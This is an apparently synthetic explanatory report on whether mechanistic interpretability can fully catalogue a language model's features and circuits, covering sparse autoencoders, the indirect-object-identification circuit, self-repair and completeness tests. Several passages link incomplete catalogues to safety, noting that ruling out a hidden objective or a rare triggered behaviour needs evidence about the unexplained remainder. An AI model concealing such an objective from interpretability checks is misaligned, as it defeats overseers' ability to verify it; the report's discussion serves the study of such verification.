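# Can a catalogue of a neural network's circuits ever be complete? The unexplained remainder in mechanistic interpretability

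## Features, circuits and what is left over

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its practitioners try to recover the steps of the computation from the network's learned numbers alone, which they compare to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hoped that reverse engineering language models would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future systems.

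Researchers have since extracted millions of candidate parts from large language models and traced how some of them combine, but every such account has left something out. How much this matters depends on what was left out and on what people want to conclude from the rest.

### How a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

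Inside the model, each token of the input has a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector begins as an entry in a lookup table, the embedding, and every layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and f(l) the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The running sum h is the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, information from an early layer stays available to all later ones unless some layer adds its negative. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last token's vector into a score for each word or fragment in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

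Each head in an attention sublayer takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current one. An MLP sublayer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The values at any of these places on a given input are the model's activations.

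### Why single neurons make poor units

Neurons look like the natural parts to study, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such parts, since one could rotate its axes and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's behaviour.

Some neurons can be understood individually. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves, each neuron at its own orientation. But it also describes a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons of this kind are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests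 and Korean text. Following a computation from neuron to neuron is harder still. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept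 all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because a strong signal along one direction also produces a weak signal along neighbouring ones. If features are rare enough, they are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can remove much of the interference.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The number of features therefore cannot be worked out from the number of neurons, which is one reason nobody knows how long a full list for a large model would be. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that features overlap in real networks either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two features lie on separate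 neurons, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the features' directions remain at right angles.

Researchers have used the word "feature" in several ways. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property of the input that people can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They preferred the third, though they granted that it is slightly circular. They objected to requiring human understanding because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might use a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. If features had to be understandable by definition, a list of them could count as complete while omitting everything the network uses that people don't understand. In this report, a feature is a unit of information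 that the model represents and uses, whether or not anyone can name it.

### Rewriting an activation

If an activation is a sum of a few active feature directions, it may be possible to work backwards from the sum to the parts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model they are studying. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it computes

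z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

The first step takes the activation h and produces a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. The function σ is a ReLU or something similar. The second step adds up the columns of D, each scaled by its coefficient, to give a reconstruction ĥ. U, D, b and c come out of training, which rewards a small squared distance between h and ĥ and also rewards, or directly enforces, a small number of nonzero coefficients. The set of columns is a dictionary and each entry in it is a latent. What the reconstruction misses is the error e, so that

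h = ĥ + e

This equation holds for every dictionary, good or bad, because e is by definition whatever ĥ lacks.

Three features in two dimensions, a geometry that Shi and colleagues use as an example, show what can end up in e. The feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), 120 degrees apart. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions and computes its coefficients by projecting h onto each one and applying a ReLU, with no biases.

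| Strengths of the three features | Activation h | Coefficients z | Reconstruction ĥ | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.87) |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 0, 2, with the third latent missing | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1.73) |

With one feature active, the projections are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. With two active, interference cancels the weaker feature completely and lowers the estimate of the stronger one from 2 to 1.5. The error then holds a quarter of the squared length of h, even though every direction in the dictionary is correct. In the last row, the error arises instead because the dictionary has no entry for the feature. The values of e alone are not enough to tell whether a latent is missing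 or misread.

In the third row, three features are active but their directions cancel, so the reconstruction has zero error even though it misses every feature. Large networks with rare features should seldom produce such an exact cancellation, but the example shows that a small error in reconstructing activations does not guarantee a full list of features.

Searching for the fewest directions that sum to h with positive coefficients would do better on the second row, recovering the strengths 2 and 1 exactly. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the less powerful SAE because they worried that a stronger search might recover information that the model itself cannot access. An SAE resembles the model's own MLP layers and should have about the same power.

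The entries are called latents rather than features partly because the researcher chooses how many there are. Shi and colleagues report that the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, said of its own release that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, since many of them probably overlap. An SAE also returns a reconstruction whether or not the model's features fit the SAE's assumptions, and it may divide one feature among several latents. Standard scores are only a limited check on these problems. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature until researchers have evidence that the model uses the information, which they usually get by intervening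 on the model.

### An early dictionary for a language model

*Towards Monosemanticity* showed early on that this approach, known as dictionary learning, yields something intelligible in a language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries, which they called "learned features" and this report calls latents.

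One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does the same job. Ablation can test whether the model uses the latent. It means replacing the activation of some part of a model with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on that part. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activation before running the rest of the model made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse. A second model, trained from a different random start, has a closely matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

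The authors chose that example because it was easy to check. For a broader view, one of them scored a small sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. He scored each latent separately over different ranges of activation strength. The median range scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The analysis excluded 460 latents that never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million.

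The researchers said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer they had explained. As a partial measure, they replaced the real MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. The predictions worsened by 21% as much as when the whole layer was set to zero, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 latents, 32 times as many, recovered 94.5%.

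Those figures do not measure the share of features found. Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail, in which each further gain takes more latents than the last, and they did not claim that every latent inside the 79% was cleanly interpretable. They also took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. The interventions give fairly solid support to a narrower claim, that some latents correspond to information this model uses.

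### Circuits

Even a perfect list of features would not show the steps of a network's computation. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Later work also applies the word to larger parts, such as whole attention heads, so a circuit is best understood as a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour.

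Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose the input mentions "Mr Dursley", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D". At the position of "urs", an attention head in an early layer stores the information that the preceding token was "D". A head in a later layer reads this information and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

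Even the first circuits were not fully explained. Olah and colleagues could read a method of detecting curves from the weights of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, and when they set all the weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. But they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

Circuits are hard to trace in terms of latents because the MLPs are nonlinear, which makes the effect of one latent on another depend on everything else in the input. Researchers can work around this with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary like an SAE but trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it can stand in for the MLP's computation. The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to a later one is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. Shi and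 colleagues caution that this number is a property of the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP accurately.

### The catalogue and the remainder

A model's catalogue would contain all its latents, the circuits that connect them, and a description in words of what each does. The remainder is whatever the catalogue does not account for. It is unrelated to the residual stream, despite the similar name.

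The unexplained remainder can mean the part of the activations that the dictionaries do not reconstruct, or the predictive performance lost when reconstructions replace the original activations. It can also mean the connections that nobody has traced, or the prompts for which no circuit explains the answer. Reducing one of these need not reduce the others, as the example with zero error and three missing features shows. Chris Olah, a co-author of several of the works above, has used "dark matter" for features that present methods may be failing to find.

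Explanations of single cases also do not automatically add up to an explanation of the model. Much recent work produces attribution graphs, which map how latents contribute to the output on one prompt. Overlapping directions create unwanted weights between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these weights a central issue in going from such graphs to an analysis of the whole model. They had originally studied single prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

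Whether a catalogue can ever be complete depends on what completeness means, since a list might contain every feature but omit how they interact, or reproduce a model's behaviour through a different mechanism from the model's own. Once completeness is defined, whether the remainder shrinks towards nothing as dictionaries grow and researchers trace more circuits is an empirical question. Measurements of SAE error at larger scales may suggest that some of it persists. If it does, the next question is which safety claims can be supported without explaining it. Good evidence about a single latent may be enough to show that it tracks a known kind of harmful request, but showing that a model contains no hidden objective also requires evidence about the remainder.

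## What it would mean for a catalogue to be complete

A catalogue could be complete in at least five senses:

- it lists every part that the model uses;
- it covers every behaviour, meaning every kind of task the model performs;
- it holds for every input, including unusual ones that nobody has tried;
- it lets people predict the model's outputs to a stated precision;
- a person can understand it.

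A catalogue can meet any one of these standards and fail another, as an invented network shows. The network receives a whole number n from 1 to 1,000 and one of two instructions. On "sum", it adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, keeping a running total. On "square", it multiplies n by itself. It also checks whether n is 777 and, if so, returns 0 whatever the instruction. The table compares six accounts of this network.

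| Account | All parts | Both behaviours | All inputs | Exact outputs | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight, in order | Yes, as numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The names of all its features, but not how they interact | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| It computes n(n+1)/2 for sums and n × n for squares, and returns 0 for 777 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The correct steps for sums, including 777, and nothing on squares | No | No | Yes, for sums | Yes, for sums | Yes |
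| The correct steps for sums and squares, and nothing on 777 | No | Yes | No | All but 777 | Yes |
| All the correct steps, with results rounded to the nearest hundred | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The account that uses the formula predicts every answer correctly but describes the wrong process. For n = 4, the network computes the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result. Testing outputs alone could not distinguish the two processes. The account that omits the check for 777 is correct for 99.9% of numbers, so it would score very well on average.

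### Why the weights are not enough

The developers of a language model already have the complete list of its weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that one could in principle write out the whole model as a single giant mathematical function, but calls such a description useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a specific context. The function gives the output for any prompt, but only by running the entire calculation, and the result doesn't show which parts of the prompt mattered or what the model would do with a slightly different one.

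Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to locate the problem. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns its representations and the steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns how the hardware carries out those steps. Researchers already know essentially everything at the implementation level, which includes the weights and matrix multiplications, so more facts of that kind would not help.

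Interpretability researchers also have advantages that other scientists lack. They can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value inside the network. These advantages suggest an argument that a complete explanation must exist. A trained network is a finite list of numbers plus a fixed procedure, and each intermediate value follows from earlier ones by known arithmetic. Every output therefore has causes that researchers can observe, so enough work should explain whatever is still unexplained.

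The premises are sound, at least for a model whose weights are available. But they establish only that every output has a complete causal record. An explanation that people can use requires two further assumptions, that a much shorter account exists and that people can understand its terms.

### When no shorter account exists

Good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions. Purely random data contain no regularities, so they cannot be explained this way.

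Suppose a network has memorised a million names, each paired with a random four-digit number. Writing out the numbers takes four million digits. In any fixed notation that uses digits, fewer than one such list in ten billion has a description more than ten digits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Researchers might still find a brief account of how the network looks up a name, and they could explain where a pair came from by finding it in the training data. But any description of which number goes with each name would have to be about as long as the list.

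Language models presumably lie between this lookup table and the pendulum. They can handle sentences that were not in their training data, so they must have learned some general structure. They also recall names, dates and other facts that do not follow from one another, and a full account of these would have to include something like a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat generalisation as what needs explaining, but acknowledge that models may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. A catalogue could therefore capture all of a model's general algorithms without covering all of its behaviour.

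Short accounts are not always understandable either. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original, but usually harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss "alien concepts", which affect a model's computation but which people could not understand even with good explanations and tools. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the assumption that such concepts are few or unimportant. The strong form says that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form says that they can understand most of it. The paper does not argue that either form is true, and it leaves their precise formulation to future work. The weak form would be enough to make interpretability worthwhile, but it would not guarantee a complete catalogue, because what people could not understand might include something that matters.

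### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have considered similar questions about the nervous system. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), discusses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations predicted many features of the pulse in many kinds of neuron, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained it, because they did not know what changed the cell membrane's permeability to ions. They could picture "activation particles" moving inside the membrane, but these were fictional. Later researchers found the proteins responsible, ion channels, and learned to isolate them, block them with drugs and alter them by mutation.

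A latent that helps to reconstruct a model's activations, but that the model does not use, would be in the same position as an activation particle. Craver requires an explanation to describe real parts, what they do and how they are organised. To show that a part is relevant, researchers can change the part and see whether the behaviour changes, as in ablation, or change the behaviour and see whether the part responds. In the second kind of test, interpretability researchers can alter a prompt so that the model performs a different task and record which latents become active.

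Finding the relevant parts of a network is not enough to make a catalogue complete. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises many interpretability studies for treating the location of components that affect a behaviour as a full explanation of it. This can create a false sense of understanding, as can words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which Craver calls filler terms when they stand in for an activity that nobody has described. A note that an attention head "processes names" may be a useful reminder of work to be done, but a catalogue full of such notes would look complete when it was not.

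Craver also points out that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some particular phenomenon, and that researchers have to describe that phenomenon fully before they can explain it. For the action potential, this includes:

- what triggers it;
- what prevents it, such as the toxin TTX, which blocks sodium channels;
- what modifies it, such as the diameter of the nerve fibre;
- how it behaves under artificial laboratory conditions.

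Two proposed mechanisms may predict the same behavior in healthy cells under normal conditions but different behavior in all other cases. Similarly, testing an explanation only on a model's typical inputs can't distinguish it from another explanation that makes different predictions only on unusual inputs.

Each circuit explains a particular phenomenon, which also limits what it can contribute to a catalogue. An account of the induction circuit might predict every continuation of repeated text without helping to explain how the same model adds two numbers. Researchers can formally test whether a circuit contains all the parts used for a task, but a perfect result would apply only to that task. To claim that a catalogue covers every behaviour, they would also need a list of the model's behaviours, and no such list exists for a general-purpose language model.

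### Matching the model's own steps

In circuit research, faithfulness usually means that a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and define a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness. It applies to an explanation in the form of an algorithm that predicts the model's intermediate activations at each layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of inputs to the extent that its predictions closely match the model's actual activations at every layer.

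When the instruction is "sum", the formula n(n+1)/2 is behaviourally faithful to the invented network, except for 777. It is not explanatorily faithful, because it leaves out the network's running total. The stricter definition rules out an account that gets the right answers by a method the network doesn't use.

This definition does not settle what completeness means, however. The full list of weights satisfies it, because running the model reproduces all its activations, so sᵢ = xᵢ everywhere. The explanation therefore has to be understandable to people as well as faithful. The definition also depends on the choice of D, and a close match on ordinary prompts does not guarantee a close match on prompts outside that distribution. Someone also has to decide how close the match must be.

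Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to provide a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. An account built from SAE latents has such a gap if it needs an error term to reproduce the model's activations, however small the error. By this standard the account is incomplete, although it may score highly on faithfulness, which is a matter of degree.

Even a complete catalogue of a model's circuits might not fully explain a product built on that model. A deployed system may run the model repeatedly, give it access to other software or have it work with other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the model alone to be insufficient for some of these systems.

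### Whether a good explanation should leave things out

Many philosophers think that a good explanation needs omissions, which have so far looked like defects. Michael Strevens argues that an explanation should contain only difference-makers, the factors that affected whether the event occurred. A review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a procedure that abstracts from a detailed causal model until only difference-makers remain. Strevens counts the result as a complete explanation. On this view, a catalogue that recorded every tiny weight would be worse than one that left out the weights with no effect on the behaviour in question.

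An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* supports leaving out detail. Smoking explains most cases of lung cancer in smokers, while any single carcinogen in the smoke explains only some of them. Replacing "smoking" with the name of one chemical adds detail but loses the general pattern. The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees and holds that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse and at most explains too much. He may be right about an ideal reader with unlimited memory, but human memory is limited, and Craver accepts that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone.

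Siegel and Craver (2023) argue in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that an explanation of how a mechanism works has to reveal something about its insides but need not reveal everything, and that more detail does not automatically improve it. They reject the reading, sometimes given to Craver's position, that an explanation should include as much detail as possible. Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan, quoted in Kohar's *Mechanistic Explanatory Texts*, propose that a complete mechanism for one outcome rather than another contains all the factors relevant to that contrast, and no others. An explanation of why a model continued "Mr D" with "urs" rather than "og" would then list whatever made that difference and could leave out the rest of the network.

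This definition works only if researchers can tell which details are relevant, and almost any detail makes some difference to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas as an example. Those who favour mechanistic explanations prefer an account in terms of molecules to one that mentions only pressure and temperature. But they usually leave out the exact forces between molecules, which also affect the gas slightly. A rule for completeness would have to justify leaving out these forces, and philosophers have not agreed on such a rule.

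An incomplete catalogue is a problem for AI safety because a detail that is irrelevant on almost every input may be decisive on a few. In the invented network, deleting the check for 777 changes nothing for the other 999 numbers. A researcher who tested only those numbers could reasonably leave the check out of an explanation of how the network adds, but leaving it out would be a serious mistake if the question were whether the network ever returns a wrong sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

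How much detail is enough therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that guarantees about a critical system may require very precise explanations, while rougher ones may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. They adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's principle that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also specify how to measure precision. Any claim that a catalogue is complete would then need a qualification, such as "complete for these behaviours, on these inputs, to within this error".

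The safety argument does not show that every detail needs an explanation. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and the explained parts alone give a score of 2. If researchers could prove that the unexplained parts never change the score by more than 0.5, the model would refuse regardless of how those parts worked. But the proof would have to cover every input in question. An average error of 0.5 on a test set would not be enough.

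## Testing whether one circuit explains one task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs one narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI), and proposed formal tests of whether their explanation left anything out. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

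The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the subject's name, before the scores become probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

### The 26 heads

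A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps. They replaced a head's contribution along one route through the model with its contribution on a prompt containing three different names, and recorded how much the logit difference changed. After finding the heads that act directly on the output, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

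| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
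| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This mean ablation preserves the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

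The circuit was tested with all the MLPs running. Ablating every MLP after the first layer made the model prefer the wrong name on average, so the task depends on those MLPs. Even a perfect list of attention heads would not explain what the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the same average for the circuit C running alone. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small if the circuit is faithful. It was 0.46 for their circuit, which achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

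A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly if either works. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, but removing C₁ would not stop the model from answering correctly, because C₂ would still work.

To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, and check that the two still perform alike. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

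|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where the backslash means "without". Here are the scores for the two-copies model, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

| Circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ only | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ only | C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimality, conversely, requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each part v there must be some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because redundancy can make a useful part look useless. Removing a piece of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is working, so C₂ has to be removed first. In the IOI circuit, removing all four S-inhibition heads left a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring one raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but some only narrowly, including a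 backup head that changed the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

K can be any subset of the 26 heads, which gives 2²⁶ possibilities, about 67 million. Testing them all was impractical, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. Random subsets and whole classes of heads both gave small incompleteness scores. The third method, which added one head at a time to reach a high score, found sets that scored up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets were hard to interpret. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

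The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by its authors' definition, although most of their samples suggested otherwise. Sampling can prove only that a circuit is incomplete, since the worst subset may be among those nobody tried. Smaller circuits would help because they have fewer subsets to test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that 13 edges have only 8,192 subsets.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one.

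### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little now copied the name, and one of the negative heads switched to favouring the correct answer. The researchers labelled eight heads as backups, using a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary.

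They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one could contribute more to the answer.

McGrath and colleagues also measured a layer's importance in two ways, by how much its output adds directly to the score of the model's preferred token and by how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be larger because ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the output.

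Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of the network compensates when a single attention head is ablated, using ordinary text and several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

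Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Before computing the output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The effect also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. For one head in the last layer of a small model, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping.

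A researcher who ablates parts one at a time and keeps only those with large effects will therefore miss parts that contribute in the intact model. Ablation also activates backup parts that were doing little before. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván point out that the test with subsets K requires a circuit to include every backup, and they call this a design decision that one can argue for or against. A researcher may not need to identify the backups to predict ordinary outputs, but must identify them to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit.

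Their post also shows that the formal test can give strange results. Suppose node A performs a task perfectly, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel each other. The circuit containing A and the +1 node gives wrong answers. It therefore fails the completeness test, which includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty. Deleting the +1 node makes the circuit pass, even though it is then missing two active nodes.

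### Ablating the circuit itself

Many researchers now use a cheaper test. They ablate the circuit and score what the rest of the model can still do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

completeness(C) = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the performance with every part ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can perform the task. In the two-copies model, a circuit with only C₁ scores 1, the worst possible result. Apart from the scaling, this is the earlier test with K equal to the whole of C, so it checks one of the 67 million subsets.

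Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, about 200 MLP neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Lower completeness scores are better in their work and in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), but some other papers reverse the scale. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which examines different circuits for the same behaviour, reports that ablating each circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. It gives those six a completeness of 0.998, on a scale where higher is better. Research on attribution graphs uses "completeness" for a different quantity, so a completeness score can't be interpreted without its definition.

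A good score on this test is also easier to get than it looks. Removing one indispensable part can destroy the behaviour, so a circuit containing only that part would score 0, even though the part may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components are too similar across unrelated tasks to isolate how a model solves any one of them. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but varied too much between examples to describe the task in general.

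### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these tests miss different parts by treating a circuit as a combination of logic gates. Two parts, A₁ and A₂, feed a third, B. In an AND gate B needs both inputs, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add up. The paper's toy network implements all three with a ReLU. Each input has a value of 1, except A₂ in the ADDER gate, which has a value of 1.5, and x is the sum of the values of the inputs that are switched on.

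| Gate | Output of B | Both on | Only A₁ on | Only A₂ on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most methods of finding circuits use noising, which starts with the model running normally and corrupts one part at a time. When both inputs to a gate are on, corrupting one changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not that of the OR gate, so neither OR input seems to matter. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one part at a time. When both inputs are off, restoring one at a time reveals both OR inputs but neither AND input.

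A method that permanently deletes parts as it goes will find only one of the two OR inputs, A₁ and A₂. Deleting A₁ first has no effect, but A₂ then becomes indispensable and stays in the circuit. Starting with A₂ would keep A₁ instead, so two runs can return different circuits for the same mechanism.

The gates also explain why each score can miss part of a circuit. To be perfectly faithful, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER input but only one input from each OR gate. To score perfectly when researchers ablate the circuit, it needs every OR and ADDER input but only one from each AND gate. A circuit with perfect scores on both would have to contain every input to all three kinds of gate, at least if its parts behaved exactly like these gates.

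Chen and colleagues added denoising to three automated methods and tested them on GPT-2 small:

- ACDC deletes connections one at a time if the output barely changes;
- EAP estimates the importance of every connection from gradients;
- Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

On IOI and two other tasks, removing the circuits found with both kinds of intervention hurt performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

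Faithfulness hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. But by their own analysis, most of the improvement could not have affected faithfulness, because once a circuit includes one input to an OR gate, adding the others does not change the score.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

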